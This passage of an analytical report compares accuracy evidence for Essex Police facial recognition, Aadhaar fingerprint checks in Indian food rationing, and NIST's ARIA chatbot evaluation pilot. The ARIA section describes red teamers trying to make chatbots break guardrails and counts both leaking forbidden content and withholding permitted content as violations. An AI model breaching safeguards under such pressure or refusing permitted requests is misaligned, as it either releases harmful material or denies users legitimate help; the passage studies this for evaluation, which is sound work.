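Light is an obvious possible explanation for the difference. All five days of the 2022 video were bright and sunny, and the Chelmsford test took place in winter. Even on sunny days, NPL's results ranged from 84% to 93%, and two deployments on Oxford Street a week apart gave 84% and 91%. Conditions on the street therefore affect the result, but the two studies differ by about 39 points, more than four times that range.

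The camera setups also differed. The Metropolitan Police covered the area with two cameras, and NPL merged sightings from both into a single pass, so one camera could pick up a participant the other missed. A test with one camera, or one that counted each camera's view separately, would produce a lower rate from the same walks. After the Chelmsford test, Corsight changed how the force manages its camera settings and raised the minimum size of a face in the live picture from 50 to 60 pixels. The earlier settings may have let the software try to match faces too small to recognise.

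NPL's participants also had nearly ideal reference photographs, taken to the police standard for custody pictures on the day they took part. The FERET results showed that recent photographs are easier to match. Jennings does not describe the reference photographs in the Cambridge test. If they were equally recent, the photographs cannot explain the difference between the two studies' results, and both studies overestimate how well the system performs with a real watchlist, which includes old custody pictures and snapshots from families.

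The actors' behaviour may also have mattered. The Metropolitan Police told participants to walk through the cameras' field of view and not to look down at their phones, whereas the Cambridge team wanted to reproduce a real deployment and also studied occlusion, when something hides part of a face. The software may have changed too. Jennings dates NPL's testing to May 2025, three months after the Chelmsford walks, and does not say which version the vans were running in February.

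Light and cameras seem the most likely main causes, but nobody has measured how much each contributed. If video of the Chelmsford walks survives, NPL could narrow down the cause by replaying it through Apollo 4 in the same way it replayed the London video. A result near 51% would suggest that the scene and the cameras were responsible, while one near 89% would suggest the software version, the settings or the counting.

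The force has a little evidence from replaying video of one of its own deployments. In Southend on 19 October 2024, the system scanned 39,401 faces against a watchlist of 1,322 people and raised five alerts, one of them false. Staff then reran the video with the threshold lowered from 55 to 40 and got the same five alerts plus four more, all for people who looked like someone on the watchlist. If those four were on the watchlist, the live system had found four of at least eight wanted people, or 50% at best. On the London video, the same change made much less difference, raising the TPIR from 89.3% to 95.4%.

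However, staff could not confirm who the four people were, and some or all of them may have been matched by mistake. A threshold of 40 lets through many more false matches. At NPL's overall rate for that setting, scaled to the Southend watchlist, about eight false alerts would be expected among 39,401 faces. At its rate for white participants, only about one would be expected.

### Did the software treat ethnic groups differently?

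Both teams found that the software recognised Black men most often. In the Cambridge test, its identification rate was about ten percentage points higher for Black actors than for white actors, and the difference was statistically significant. In NPL's test, it identified 94% of Black men and 86% of white men on average, but NPL did not find the variation significant.

These results conflict less than they seem to. A difference that is not significant could be due to chance, but the groups may still differ. NPL's gap between Black and white men is about three standard errors, which would have been significant if NPL had planned to compare only those two groups. It instead compared six groups at once, a more demanding test that guards against picking the most striking pair afterwards. NPL also notes that more Black participants attended on the day with the best results, so part of the gap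 probably reflects the conditions that day.

Whether the difference is unfair depends on whose interests count. Bland told Wilding and Booth that an offender who walks past the Essex cameras is more likely to be identified if they are Black, and that this warrants further investigation. NPL gives more weight to false alerts, because they can lead officers to stop someone who is not on the list.

The evidence on false alerts is thinner but points to a disadvantage for Black people. In the Cambridge test, four of the six people misidentified were Black, although Black actors made up only 23.8% of the 2,251 observations. Briefly's *UK cops suspend live facial recog as study finds racial bias* quotes the report as calling the imbalance "unlikely to be due to chance alone" but suggestive rather than conclusive. If the six errors were independent, four or more would involve Black people by chance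 about 3% of the time. They may not be independent, because NPL's data show that one face can cause several errors.

With the full list of 180,000 and a threshold of 50, NPL found a false alert rate of 2.67% for Black women and zero for white women, and the variation between groups was statistically significant. At 55 the difference was in the same direction, but seven false alerts were too few to establish it. NPL's conclusion that the algorithm is "equitable" at 55 is therefore partly a result of the small number of errors. NPL also considers whether a difference matters in practice. With a list of 1,800 and a threshold of 50, it would expect a false alert for about one Black woman in 3,700, well within the national guideline of one in 1,000, and it rates the algorithm equitable under those settings too.

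Essex Police wrote that neither study found evidence of disproportionate false identification. This claim is defensible at the threshold the force uses, but not at the lower thresholds NPL tested.

### The pause and the restart

The force stopped its deployments on 26 August 2025, and accounts of the reason differ. Jennings attributes the pause to three false alerts in nine days, but also lists it among the responses to the Cambridge study. In its public statements, the force mentions only the possible bias. The public learned of the pause in March 2026 from an audit by the Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data protection regulator, according to Computer Weekly's *Essex Police halts live facial recognition over bias and accuracy risks*.

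By then Corsight had changed its software, and the force believed the update had corrected the bias, according to Vibe 107.6's *Essex Police pauses use of live facial recognition cameras*. The dates suggest that both studies tested earlier software, so neither can confirm that the update worked. Deployments resumed in April 2026, still at a threshold of 55. Since then 353,000 faces have been scanned, according to a company announcement in Biometric Update's *Essex Police resume Corsight AI LFR with 57 arrests, no false matches*.

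### The misses that no log records

Jennings gives the force's totals up to February 2026, in practice up to the pause. In 76 deployments, the system scanned 2,586,230 faces and raised 350 positive alerts and four false ones, and officers made 120 arrests. Police in England and Wales had scanned 13.3 million faces by September 2025, according to Police Professional's *Report calls for national police LFR coordination capability*, and Essex's total is about a fifth of that number.

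The log does not show how many wanted people walked past without triggering an alert, because nobody checks the identity of people who don't trigger one. False alerts usually come to light because an operator, and often an officer, checks who the person is after an alert.

With a TPIR from another test, anyone can estimate the missing number:

misses = correct alerts × (1 − TPIR) ÷ TPIR.

If the system recognises 89% of the wanted people who pass its cameras, as in NPL's test, 350 correct alerts imply about 43 misses. If it recognises 50.7%, as measured in Chelmsford, they imply about 340. Choosing between these estimates requires knowing how many wanted people passed the cameras during deployments, which the log doesn't record. Both estimates also assume that real suspects are as easy to recognise as actors, though some suspects have good reason to hide their faces.

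Even TPIR leaves out wanted people nearby who never come within range of the cameras. *Predicting Success of Live Facial Recognition Operational Deployments* (2024) treats this as a separate probability and simulates how crowds move around the van, the cameras and the sign that announces them. If a wanted person reads the sign and turns down a side street, the operation has missed them, but the software's score is unaffected.

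The log can show that something has changed. The force's website lists 16 deployments after the restart, in which the system scanned 281,344 faces and raised 145 alerts, or one for every 1,940 faces. Before the pause, it raised one for about every 7,400. The watchlists were similar in size, averaging about 2,000 people before the pause and ranging from 1,872 to 2,645 after it.

Better recognition by the new software cannot explain the whole increase. If the old system found 51% of the wanted people who passed, finding all of them would only about double the alerts, but they nearly quadrupled. Perhaps the force now chooses places or watchlists with more wanted people nearby. The 60-pixel rule may also have reduced the number of faces that the system counts, which would raise the alert rate even if the system found no one new.

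### Four false alerts instead of 45

The false alert rate in the log looks far better than the laboratory result. NPL's rate for a list of 1,800 was one in 57,000, which would mean about 45 false alerts among 2,586,230 faces. The force recorded four, or about one in 650,000.

Part of the explanation is that the prediction rests on very little data. Without the one woman who probably caused five of NPL's seven false alerts, the predicted rate falls to about one in 200,000, and the expected number of false alerts to 13. NPL's participants also differed from the people on Essex streets. More than a quarter were Black, and none of the white participants had a false alert at 55. Most people in Essex are white, so based on NPL's own figures, we would expect a lower rate there.

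The two counts may also measure different things. NPL counted each pass once, however many times the cameras detected the person. If the police system counts a face again whenever someone reappears from behind a lamp post, its 2.6 million "faces seen" represent far fewer passes.

Some false alerts may also have gone unrecorded. The force's definition of a false alert includes those an operator rejects on the screen, and operators would presumably catch many errors that way. Yet in at least three of the four recorded cases, officers had approached or stopped the person. Either operators rarely saw an obvious mistake, or they dismissed some without logging them. The newer records also seem inconsistent, since they list one deployment with no incorrect alerts but one incorrect intervention.

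The force's public explanation adds to the confusion. On its website, the force says the four false alerts came from "more than 108,000 faces", about a twenty-fourth of the total Jennings gives. It also equates a false alert rate of under 0.2% with fewer than one in 57,000, although 0.2% is one in 500. The two rates seem to come from different columns of NPL's results, one for a watchlist of 180,000 and the other for 1,800.

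According to the website, poor images caused all four errors, but Jennings's account only partly supports this. In two cases the watchlist picture was very small or had low resolution, and the software should have refused it. In the third, the picture was of reasonable quality and the score was 55.19, barely over the threshold. In the fourth, the picture was a large file showing a missing child from the side, and the system matched it to a stranger with a score of 75.46. A higher threshold would not have prevented that error. NPL saw no false alert above 61, but its test was unlikely to reveal such an error because its watchlist consisted of custody photographs, for which people face the camera.

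Paul Taylor, the police's chief scientific adviser, told the force that lowering the threshold from 55 to 51 would identify 1.7% more people but add 0.23% to false alarms, and that this was not necessarily worth it. The 0.23% applies to NPL's list of 180,000. Scaling NPL's figures to a list of 2,000 and applying them to the faces in the log gives an estimate of about 66 extra false alerts and seven extra identifications, which supports Taylor's advice.

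But NPL's figures also predict about 49 false alerts at the existing threshold with a list of that size, and the force recorded four. If NPL's figures overestimate the extra false alerts from a lower threshold to the same degree, there would be about five extra. A lower threshold could also add more than seven identifications if the system misses as many people as it did in Chelmsford. The Cambridge team recommended a lower threshold, according to Jennings. The Essex evidence suggests a stronger case for one than the NPL results do, although it would probably also widen the difference in false alerts between Black and white people.

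### Errors per face or errors per alert

The Metropolitan Police ran ten test deployments of live facial recognition between 2016 and 2019 and began operational use in early 2020 (Fussey and Murray, 2023, *Policing Uses of Live Facial Recognition in the United Kingdom*). University of Essex researchers attended six of the trials and found that only eight of 42 matches were correct. The headline figure was 81% inaccuracy, and the force attacked the findings (Thompson, 2019, *MPS facial recognition system inaccurate in four out of five cases*).

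The 81% is a share of alerts. Dividing the same 34 errors by the number of faces scanned gives a far smaller figure. If the cameras had scanned 50,000 people, for example, the error rate would be 0.07%. Both calculations would be correct. (Some of the 34 may not have been errors at all, since officers can lose sight of someone before confirming who it is.)

When police in Western Australia reported on a five-month trial in November 2026, they divided nine incorrect alerts by the 1,380,882 faces scanned and announced an error rate of 0.00065%. Civil Liberties Australia disputes the calculation, according to Bot Mutiny's *WA Police Facial Recognition Trial* (2026). The trial led to 122 arrests, contact with 146 registered sex offenders and ten welfare checks. If each of these came from a separate correct alert, about 3% of alerts were wrong.

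For Essex, the corresponding figures are 0.00015% of faces and 1.1% of alerts. The second figure is still much better than in the London trials, though the software, thresholds and watchlists all differed.

The rate per face matters to a shopper who wants to know the chance of a false alert, but an officer deciding how far to trust an alert needs the share of alerts that are wrong. That share also depends on how many wanted people are in the crowd. Neither rate measures how likely the cameras are to find an offender, which matters to the victim of a crime. A higher threshold would probably improve both rates, but it would also cause more misses, which would not appear in the log.

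### Arrests and crime

The number of arrests rose from 120 before the pause to 162 by the end of May 2026, according to Your Thurrock's *Essex Police make 38 Live Facial Recognition arrests in May* (2026). Arrests are closer to an outcome measure than alerts are, but the police would have caught some of these people anyway. Estimating the benefit would require a comparison, for example with similar suspects the police left off the watchlist.

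The Cambridge team found no noticeable effect on crime during or after deployments, according to Big Brother Watch, which campaigns against the technology. This result is probably better evidence about deterrence than about the value of catching particular offenders. A van that spends a few hours in a town centre could lead to the arrest of a dangerous person without detectably changing local crime figures. Cardiff University researchers studied 69 trials that South Wales Police ran between 2017 and 2020, and could not quantify what effect, if any, the technology had on crime prevention, Computer Weekly reports.

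## Fingerprint checks for food rations in India

In the Indian state of Jharkhand, economists compared how much subsidised food people received with and without a fingerprint check at collection. They could do this because the state government introduced the check in some areas before others, using a lottery to decide which areas went first. The airport audits and police logs couldn't be used to determine what would have happened without face recognition.

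The check relies on Aadhaar, a national identity system that had issued cards to almost 1.3 billion people by 2021. The Unique Identification Authority of India (UIDAI) stores each person's Aadhaar number with their fingerprints and iris scans. To prove their identity, a person gives the number and puts a finger on a scanner, and UIDAI checks both against its database and returns a yes or no.

### From 98% in a trial to 88% in government services

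UIDAI published its first report on the accuracy of these checks in March 2012, after a trial with about 50,000 people. According to Usha Ramanathan, a legal researcher and critic of the project, the report put accuracy at 96.5% with one finger, and 99.3% with two fingers and up to three attempts. *Failure Rate of Biometric Authentication* (2018), by the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology, summarised the government's 2012 results for parliament as 98% for fingerprints and 99% for irises.

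Ramanathan points out that the trial behind these figures first identified each person's best finger, and that the report judged some people unsuitable for reliable fingerprint authentication. Some scanners also did much better than others. In July 2012 STQC, a government testing body, tried 36 combinations of scanner and software on more than 5,000 residents of Delhi (*Summary of Performance Testing for Authentication Device (Finger Print Scanner) Certification*). That staged test included no impostors, so it measured only how often the equipment rejected genuine users.

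In everyday use, between 90.9% and 95.0% of biometric checks matched each year from 2013 to early 2018, according to the ministry. UIDAI's chief executive told the Supreme Court in March 2018 that the success rate for government services had fallen from 96.4% in 2013 to 88%, according to The Quint's *Aadhaar Authentication for Govt Services Fails 12% of Time*. That 12% failure rate is six times the 2% expected from the trial's 98% success rate.

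Part of the reason may be that welfare programmes serve many manual labourers and elderly people, whose fingerprints are often worn. Agencies may also have skipped the steps that made the trial successful. Eight years after the trial, UIDAI's *Best practices for fingerprint authentication* (2020) still urged them to find each person's best finger and scan two fingers.

### What a failed check means

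UIDAI disputes that these figures measure failure. The ministry told parliament that a "no" could result from an impostor, a badly placed finger or a mistyped number, and the log does not record which. ThePrint's *Aadhaar authentication failure in Supreme Court is a fake issue*, an opinion piece defending the system, reports that bank agents in one state could pay people manually after more than five failed attempts, and that some agents deliberately caused mismatches to use the manual procedure and steal the money. Anyone counting failures from the log would have included these correct rejections.

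The success rate also depends on whether attempts or people are counted. In Rajasthan, fewer than a quarter of beneficiaries passed on the first attempt, but about 96% passed within four, according to a survey cited in *Integrating Biometric Authentication in India's Welfare Programs* (Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar, 2022). If every attempt had an independent 25% chance of success, only about 68% of people would have passed within four. People probably learned to place their fingers better, or tried different ones.

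More fundamentally, a failed check does not necessarily leave anyone without food. According to Identity Week's *UIDAI denies age is a factor in authentication*, UIDAI told the Supreme Court that failures "do not mean exclusion", because the law obliges agencies to offer another way to prove identity. Suppose the scanner rejects a widow five times and the shopkeeper then gives her rice under the exception rules. The log records five failures, but she has her food. Her neighbour, who has no Aadhaar number, may go home with nothing and never appear in the log. An error rate only describes the system's answers, so measuring outcomes here would require asking both of them how much rice they took home.

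### What the lottery tested

India's Public Distribution System sells subsidised grain to poor households through local ration shops run by dealers. In *Identity Verification Standards in Welfare Programs*, Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar (2025) studied what happened when the state of Jharkhand required customers to authenticate with Aadhaar, India's biometric ID system. The experiment covered 132 sub-districts with about 15 million beneficiaries. A lottery assigned about two-thirds of the sub-districts to get fingerprint scanners first, starting in 2016, while shops in the rest carried on as before.

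The lottery therefore randomised the timing of the new requirement by area. It did not decide which individuals had to scan a finger. The researchers surveyed several thousand households about what they had received and what it had cost them to collect it, and matched their answers to government records of the grain sent to shops. They needed both sources to calculate leakage, the food that disappears on the way:

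leakage = value of food the government supplied − value of food households received.

In the first phase, the scanners did not reduce leakage. Neither the amount of grain the government sent to shops nor the amount the average household received changed much. The time and money that households spent collecting rations rose by about 17%, but this was only a few rupees a month.

The average understates the loss to households that had not linked an Aadhaar number to their ration card before the experiment. These were about 23% of households, and the value of the food they received fell by about 10%. Spread over all households, that is a loss of only about 2%, which a survey could easily fail to distinguish from chance. The researchers found it because they examined these households separately.

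### When the government began to count the grain

The second phase, reconciliation, started in July 2017. Until then, a shop's monthly allocation had not depended on how much grain it sold. Now the government used the scanners' transaction records to work out how much grain each shop should still have, and sent that much less.

Suppose a shop receives 1,000 kg a month, sells 800 kg and diverts 200 kg to the black market. Under reconciliation, the government assumes the missing 200 kg is still in the shop and sends only 800 kg the next month. The dealer can stop stealing and sell all 800 kg, or keep stealing and leave customers short. If the dealer sells 740 kg and diverts 60 kg, leakage falls by 140 kg, but customers get 60 kg less. The government's accounts would show a saving of 200 kg whatever the dealer does.

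In Jharkhand, both leakage and the amount of food households received fell after reconciliation began. Muralidharan and colleagues estimate that 1.5 to 2 million legitimate beneficiaries lost access to their benefits at some point over the whole course of the reforms.

The evidence for the second phase is weaker than for the first. By then the government had brought scanners to the comparison areas too, and it introduced reconciliation in both groups. The researchers therefore had to rely largely on changes over time, which could partly reflect other events. They could still compare the two groups, but the areas that got scanners first had longer transaction records, so the government had more missing grain to deduct there.

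This difference led to a public dispute. In *Balancing corruption and exclusion*, the economist Jean Drèze and colleagues objected that summaries of the study gave the impression that it had experimental evidence that authentication reduced leakage. They were right on that point, because the randomised comparison of authentication alone found no reduction. But the fall in leakage after reconciliation still matters, and reconciliation could not have worked in this form without the scanners' records.

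### Causes outside the fingerprint matcher

A perfect fingerprint matcher would not have changed the main results much. It could not have helped households with no linked Aadhaar number, because the system had no stored fingerprint to compare with theirs. This is closer to what biometric testers call a failure to enrol, in which a system never stores a usable reference sample, than to a failure to acquire. But the cause here is in government records, and the person's fingerprints may be readable.

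Connectivity was another problem, because many scanners had to reach the Aadhaar database over a mobile network. Drèze and other researchers surveyed 890 households in Jharkhand in 2017. Households averaged 1.5 trips a month where shops authenticated customers online, compared with 1.1 where the devices worked offline, though Muralidharan and colleagues, who summarise the study in their review, caution that the difference may not be statistically significant. In Rajasthan, 70% of the people who were refused rations after a failed check had to come back the next day. If the scanner then accepts them, they count as successes in a tally of who eventually got through, even though they may have lost a day's wages.

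Dealers' incentives explain why leakage did not fall at first. Muralidharan and colleagues distinguish identity fraud, in which someone collects food in the name of a person who does not exist or is not present, from quantity fraud, in which a dealer gives a real customer less than they are owed. A fingerprint check can stop identity fraud, but a dealer can scan a customer's finger correctly and still hand over 20 kg of rice instead of 25 kg. The first-phase result suggests that most of the leakage in Jharkhand was quantity fraud. Reconciliation changed what dealers could gain by stealing without changing the fingerprint matcher.

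The exception rules also mattered. Jharkhand's ration shops were supposed to be able to send a one-time password to a customer's phone, but few customers had a working number correctly linked to Aadhaar. For wage payments, officials in Andhra Pradesh used simpler methods, such as taking fingerprints on paper or having a trusted local official vouch for the person. These methods seem to have reduced exclusion considerably.

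Biometric checks had different results in an earlier experiment in Andhra Pradesh. Between 2010 and 2012, the same three economists randomised the rollout of biometric smartcards for pensions and wages from a public employment scheme, in eight districts with about 20 million rural residents. They interviewed nearly 16,000 households. Workers waited 29% less time for their wages and spent 19% less time collecting them. Their weekly earnings from the scheme rose by 24% with no increase in government spending, and leakage fell by 41%.

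The smartcards may have done better partly because the reform changed who handled the money. Previously, the official who reported how much work people had done also handled their wages. The new system paid workers through a bank and its local agents. The experiment measured the combined effect of the cards and the new payment route, so it cannot show how much the fingerprint check contributed.

### The case for Aadhaar

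The government presents the system's reach as a success. In July 2026 it reported that 99.7% of ration cards were linked to Aadhaar and 99.8% of ration shops had electronic sales devices, according to Kashmir Life's *Centre Says 99.7 Per Cent PDS Ration Cards Aadhaar-Linked*. A high linking rate removes one cause of the losses in Jharkhand if officials achieved it by linking people's cards rather than cancelling unlinked ones.

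The government has also claimed large savings, including $2.1 billion in food subsidies from removing 23 million duplicate beneficiaries. Muralidharan and colleagues object that nobody can interpret such a figure without checking who was on the deleted records, since removing a real family saves as much money as removing a fictitious one.

Better evidence for the government comes from cooking gas. The review describes a study by Barnwal of what happened when the government began paying gas subsidies directly to customers authenticated through Aadhaar and then unexpectedly stopped. Households' purchases of subsidised gas fell by 11–14% under the new system. After it ended, purchases recovered and black-market prices fell by 13–19%, presumably because dealers were diverting subsidised gas again. The price change is hard to explain if the system had only excluded genuine customers, though it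 may also have excluded some. Burt (2026) reports in *Aadhaar biometrics rule for subsidies effectively makes India's digital ID mandatory* that the government requires biometric authentication for subsidised refills from October 2026.

Surveys also suggest that Aadhaar is not the main obstacle to getting rations. In a large 2019 survey, Aadhaar problems had kept 1.5% of respondents from getting food rations, while other problems had kept out 3.2%. Satisfaction was high, at 67% even among people who had lost access to some service because of Aadhaar. But 1.5% is a substantial addition to 3.2%, and satisfaction is a poor guide to harm when people are used to having trouble getting what the state owes them.

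Muralidharan and colleagues support biometric authentication if governments introduce it carefully. They conclude in their review that it has reduced leakage in several settings, and that its effect on beneficiaries depends on how officials run it. They recommend that governments provide offline alternatives for people whose checks fail, survey beneficiaries continuously to catch exclusion early, and put beneficiaries' experience ahead of savings. The two experiments support this view but do not show which safeguards would have prevented most of the losses in Jharkhand.

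### What randomisation adds and what it costs

The Jharkhand study was an unusually large operational evaluation, with real shops and real customers. Random assignment also made it possible to estimate credibly what would have happened without the scanners. Some families would have missed out on rations anyway, and a survey of only the areas with scanners would have had to rely on people's own explanations of why. With random assignment, harvests, dishonest dealers and bad roads should have affected both groups about equally, apart from chance. Drèze's comparison of online and offline shops was not randomised, and places with a poor mobile signal probably differ in other ways too.

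A lottery of this kind is difficult to arrange because a government has to let researchers influence the order of its rollout and keep some areas waiting, in Andhra Pradesh for two years. Randomising whole sub-districts also makes the experiment less precise than randomising individuals would. People in the same sub-district share officials, suppliers and mobile networks, so for many purposes the sample size is closer to the 132 sub-districts than to the 15 million beneficiaries.

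Timing is another difficulty. The Jharkhand reforms took place in 2016 and 2017, but the final paper did not appear until March 2025. An evaluation this slow can inform later reforms, but it comes too late for families who lost their rations during the ones it studied. Researchers could hardly repeat the original comparison now, because almost every ration shop in India has a device.

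## NIST's attempt to test AI applications at three levels

More than two decades after dividing biometric tests into three types, NIST tested AI applications at three levels. Its programme, Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA), ran a pilot with seven applications from five organisations. Amironesei, Godil and colleagues reported on the pilot in *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)* (November 2025). Model testing used fixed prompts. In red teaming, people deliberately tried to make the applications fail. In field testing, recruited users tried them on ordinary tasks.

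ARIA is linked to biometrics mostly through shared staff. Mark Przybocki, who co-wrote the 2000 article on biometric testing, is chief of NIST's Information Access Division and spoke for ARIA in GovCIO Media & Research's *NIST Launches ARIA to Redefine How AI Is Evaluated*. He said that a single number is often not enough to characterise how well a complex AI system performs. Jonathan Fiscus, who co-wrote the pilot report, had written a paper on good evaluation practice with Przybocki and another co-author of the 2000 article (Martin, Garofolo and colleagues, 2004). But none of the pilot report's seven references concerns biometrics, and ARIA's three levels do not match the three types of biometric test.

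### Spoilers, recipes and travel plans

Developers submitted chatbots for one or more of three tasks. The first was to discuss a television series without revealing anything beyond the episode the user had reached. The second was to plan meals around a person's diet and allergies, and the third was to plan trips with real places, workable routes and realistic costs.

The *NIST Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) Pilot Evaluation Plan* (Schwartz, Fiscus and colleagues, 2024) uses each task as a harmless stand-in for a more serious risk. Spoilers represent dangerous information, for example about biological materials. The meal-planning task represents AI that works worse for some groups of people, and the travel task represents confident false statements.

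Model testing used only 16 prompts, all printed in NIST (2025), with three about television, eight about meals and five about travel. Seven of the meal prompts were about hamburgers and hot dogs for the Fourth of July, with variations such as a vegetarian guest, a nut allergy or a $50 budget, and the eighth was a follow-up question about the ingredients. NIST kept this level small on purpose because it assumed that developers had already tested their applications thoroughly. It used the prompts only to confirm that an application worked as claimed.

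Red teamers tried to break each application's guardrails, the rules about what it should tell users and what it should withhold. A travel planner, for example, might give directions when asked how to drive from San Diego to Honolulu. Field testers received a general request, such as to imagine they were planning a meal, and filled in the details themselves. They chatted with the application until they felt they had what they needed, then answered a questionnaire.

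A chatbot could violate a guardrail either by releasing forbidden content or by withholding permitted content. These errors resemble a false match and a false non-match, which biometric testers report separately, but ARIA's annotators recorded both as violations. A chatbot that reveals every ending and one that refuses to discuss the series could therefore have the same violation rate, though their developers would need to make opposite changes.

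### From annotations to a risk score

ARIA had no ground truth. According to the plan, chatbots have too many uses for tests that depend on it. Instead, seven annotators judged 508 dialogues, making 1,582 annotations. Asked whether a chatbot had violated a guardrail, they answered yes 185 times and no 445 times, and could not tell 111 times. NIST also lists a set of "calibrated" judgments, with 49 yes and 218 no. Of the definite answers, 29% were yes in the first set and 18% in the second. Some of the difference may come from the choice of dialogues, but a rate that varies this much is an unreliable substitute for ground truth.

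NIST combined the annotations and questionnaires into a score called the Contextual Robustness Index (CoRIx), which *Branching Out* (Greenberg, Hall and colleagues, 2025) describes as a tree. Individual annotations and questionnaire answers are at the bottom, converted to a scale from 0 to 10, where higher means riskier. NIST first summarises the responses to each question across dialogues. It then combines the questions into one score from the annotators and another from the testers, and averages the two to get a score for the testing level. Model testing has no score from testers, because an engineer typically ran the script. The overall score is the highest of the three levels' scores.

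NIST published example scores for three applications.

| Application | Model testing | Red teaming | Field testing | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, travel | 0.72 | 2.88 | 2.36 | 2.88 |
| B, TV spoilers | 2.29 | 3.55 | 4.29 | 4.29 |
| C, meal planning | 6.30 | 3.39 | 2.80 | 6.30 |

For the travel application's field test, the annotators' score was 3.06 and the testers' score was 1.67, for an average of 2.36. Red teaming gave the highest of the three results, so the overall score is 2.88.

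In the pilot, "risk" meant only a lack of validity and reliability, which is roughly how far an application fell short of doing its job. An incomplete answer or a stilted conversation raised the risk score even if it could not have harmed anyone.

### Fixed prompts that erred in both directions

Judging by the published scores, the fixed prompts understated the risk in field testing for the travel and television applications and overstated it for the meal planner. But the levels used different sets of questions. Annotators answered five questions about the fixed prompts, covering basic function, response quality, guardrail violations, out-of-date information and usefulness. For field testing, they answered the same five and at least two more, and the testers also filled in questionnaires.

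In field testing, the three applications scored 7.41, 7.42 and 7.42 on one of the extra questions, which was about superfluous information. They did different tasks, so they are unlikely to have been this similar in how much superfluous information they gave. The question's category had only 65 annotations in the whole pilot, so the similarity probably reflects the scoring more than the applications.

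A fairer comparison averages only the five questions that annotators answered at every level. The table gives that average, followed by the score for guardrail violations alone.

| Application | Measure | Model testing | Red teaming | Field testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, travel | Five shared questions | 0.72 | 3.04 | 2.13 |
| A, travel | Guardrail violations | 3.00 | 3.87 | 3.42 |
| B, TV spoilers | Five shared questions | 2.29 | 3.74 | 2.88 |
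| B, TV spoilers | Guardrail violations | 5.00 | 5.40 | 3.26 |
| C, meal planning | Five shared questions | 6.30 | 3.41 | 2.84 |
| C, meal planning | Guardrail violations | 5.33 | 4.24 | 2.50 |

The fixed prompts still err in both directions, but for the television application the gap between model and field testing shrinks from 2.0 points to 0.6. On guardrail violations, the question closest to safety, that application looked worse under fixed prompts than in ordinary use.

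The television application's high field score came mainly from users' middling answers about helpfulness, completeness and satisfaction. The typical answer to each of these three questions was the midpoint of the scale, which converts to 5.00. The score for revealing spoilers was 0.00, the best possible. CoRIx takes the median of the five questions that counted, which is 5.00, while the mean would have been 3.33. Using the mean would have lowered the field score from 4.29 to about 3.46, and red teaming would then have set the overall score.

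Testers and annotators also disagreed about spoilers. The annotators scored guardrail violations in the same field tests at 3.26. A tester who has not seen the later episodes may not recognise a spoiler. The annotators also counted information that the chatbot wrongly withheld, which the testers' question did not cover. The pilot plan had proposed measuring the gap between what users saw and what they noticed, which is one of the more useful things a trial with people can reveal.

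The meal planner is the most puzzling case. Greenberg and colleagues suggest that users may have missed problems that annotators spotted, that the model may handle single automated prompts badly, or that the prompts may not have resembled real requests. The first explanation can't explain much, because the annotators also scored the field dialogues far lower than the fixed prompts, so the other two seem more likely. One scripted prompt asked for hot dogs, "the more raw, the better", and another complained that there was no cheese in the ingredients, regardless of what the chatbot had just suggested.

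The gap between the algorithm's score and the share of passengers confirmed at US airports came mostly from steps the algorithm test had left out. This explanation works less well for ARIA, because every application had to go through all three levels. The levels differed mainly in what people typed and who judged the answers. The closer biometric parallel is NIST's fingerprint test, in which one package's error rate more than tripled between databases. For chatbots, the choice of prompts may matter at least as much as the parts of the product that a benchmark leaves out.

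### How much the scores can support

The evidence for this is thin. Greenberg and colleagues report 19 field testers and 51 red teamers, and the scores are based on annotations from 196 sessions. If 19 people each use an application once, a failure that affects one session in 20 has a 38% chance of never appearing. NIST has not yet worked out margins of error for CoRIx, so nobody can tell whether a gap of 0.6 points is a real difference or due to chance.

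Taking the highest of the three levels' scores as the overall score makes this worse. The rule is cautious because good results at one level can't offset bad results at another. But small samples are more likely to produce extreme scores by chance, and the meal planner's overall score of 6.30 comes from eight prompts about one barbecue. Greenberg and colleagues acknowledge that the high scores came from small samples and carried through to the overall score.

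The scores also don't show which application is best. The three examples use different models for different tasks, and NIST warns against comparing them. With seven applications and three tasks, at least one task must have had three or more entrants, which NIST could have ranked. It chose not to publish a ranking because it could not yet measure the uncertainty. That was sensible, but it means the pilot can't identify the most promising approaches, which is one of the main purposes of a technology evaluation.

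The stand-in tasks also make the results harder to apply to frontier AI. NIST reasoned that a proxy removes the dangerous content but keeps the behaviour involved in looking for it, so researchers can watch people try to extract forbidden information without giving them any. But a rule against spoilers may be only an instruction to the chatbot, whereas frontier developers train models to refuse dangerous requests and often add separate filters. A model could leak endings and still protect information about pathogens, or the reverse. To find out whether the proxy works, researchers would have to test a range of applications on both kinds of content and see whether the same ones failed. Until someone does, the spoiler results are evidence about the test method more than about how well applications protect dangerous information.

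### ARIA's field testing is a scenario evaluation

ARIA's "field testing" lacked the real site, real users and real consequences of an operational evaluation, although the term suggests one. NIST recruited the testers, gave them imaginary goals, and had them use several applications in turn. Under the pilot plan, each chatbot ran through an interface that NIST supplied and had to start every session in the same state, so it could not learn about a user over time as some commercial products do.

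The test also did not measure consequences. People reported in the questionnaire how likely they were to cook the meal or take the trip, which measures intention. Measuring outcomes would have required finding out whether the person with the nut allergy ate the meal and what happened next.

This was a scenario evaluation by the biometric definitions, because live people used complete systems in a staged setting. It most resembles the study in which people photographed their own identity documents with their own phones, since ARIA's testers also supplied some of the material, such as their own diets and favourite shows. NIST mostly describes it the same way. The pilot plan refers to "quasi-real world conditions", and Schwartz, Waters and colleagues (2024) say in *The Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) Program Evaluation Design Document* that the test environment simulates deployment.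 ARIA's leader told AFCEA, a US defence and technology association, that the programme was not designed for operational or certification purposes.

This matters because the plan called for field testing to measure, among other things, how often people encounter harmful or helpful information in regular use. A staged trial can estimate how often a chatbot fails on a given kind of request, but it can't show the overall frequency, because that also depends on how many such requests real users make, and in ARIA, NIST chose the tasks.

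ARIA's model testing also does not fully match a technology evaluation. Every entrant in a task received the same fixed prompts, but the prompts went to the whole application, including any filters the developer had added. The pilot therefore produced no model-level score in the strict sense. It also produced no operational result to compare with such a score.

### Why red teaming does not fit the split

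Red teaming differs from ordinary testing in what the user is trying to do. It can belong to any of the three biometric types, which differ in how much of the system and its setting is real. A tester can replay a fixed list of attacks against a bare model, invite people to attack a complete product in a laboratory, or let them attack a product already in public use. ARIA's red teaming used recruited people and staged tasks, in the same kind of setting as its field testing.

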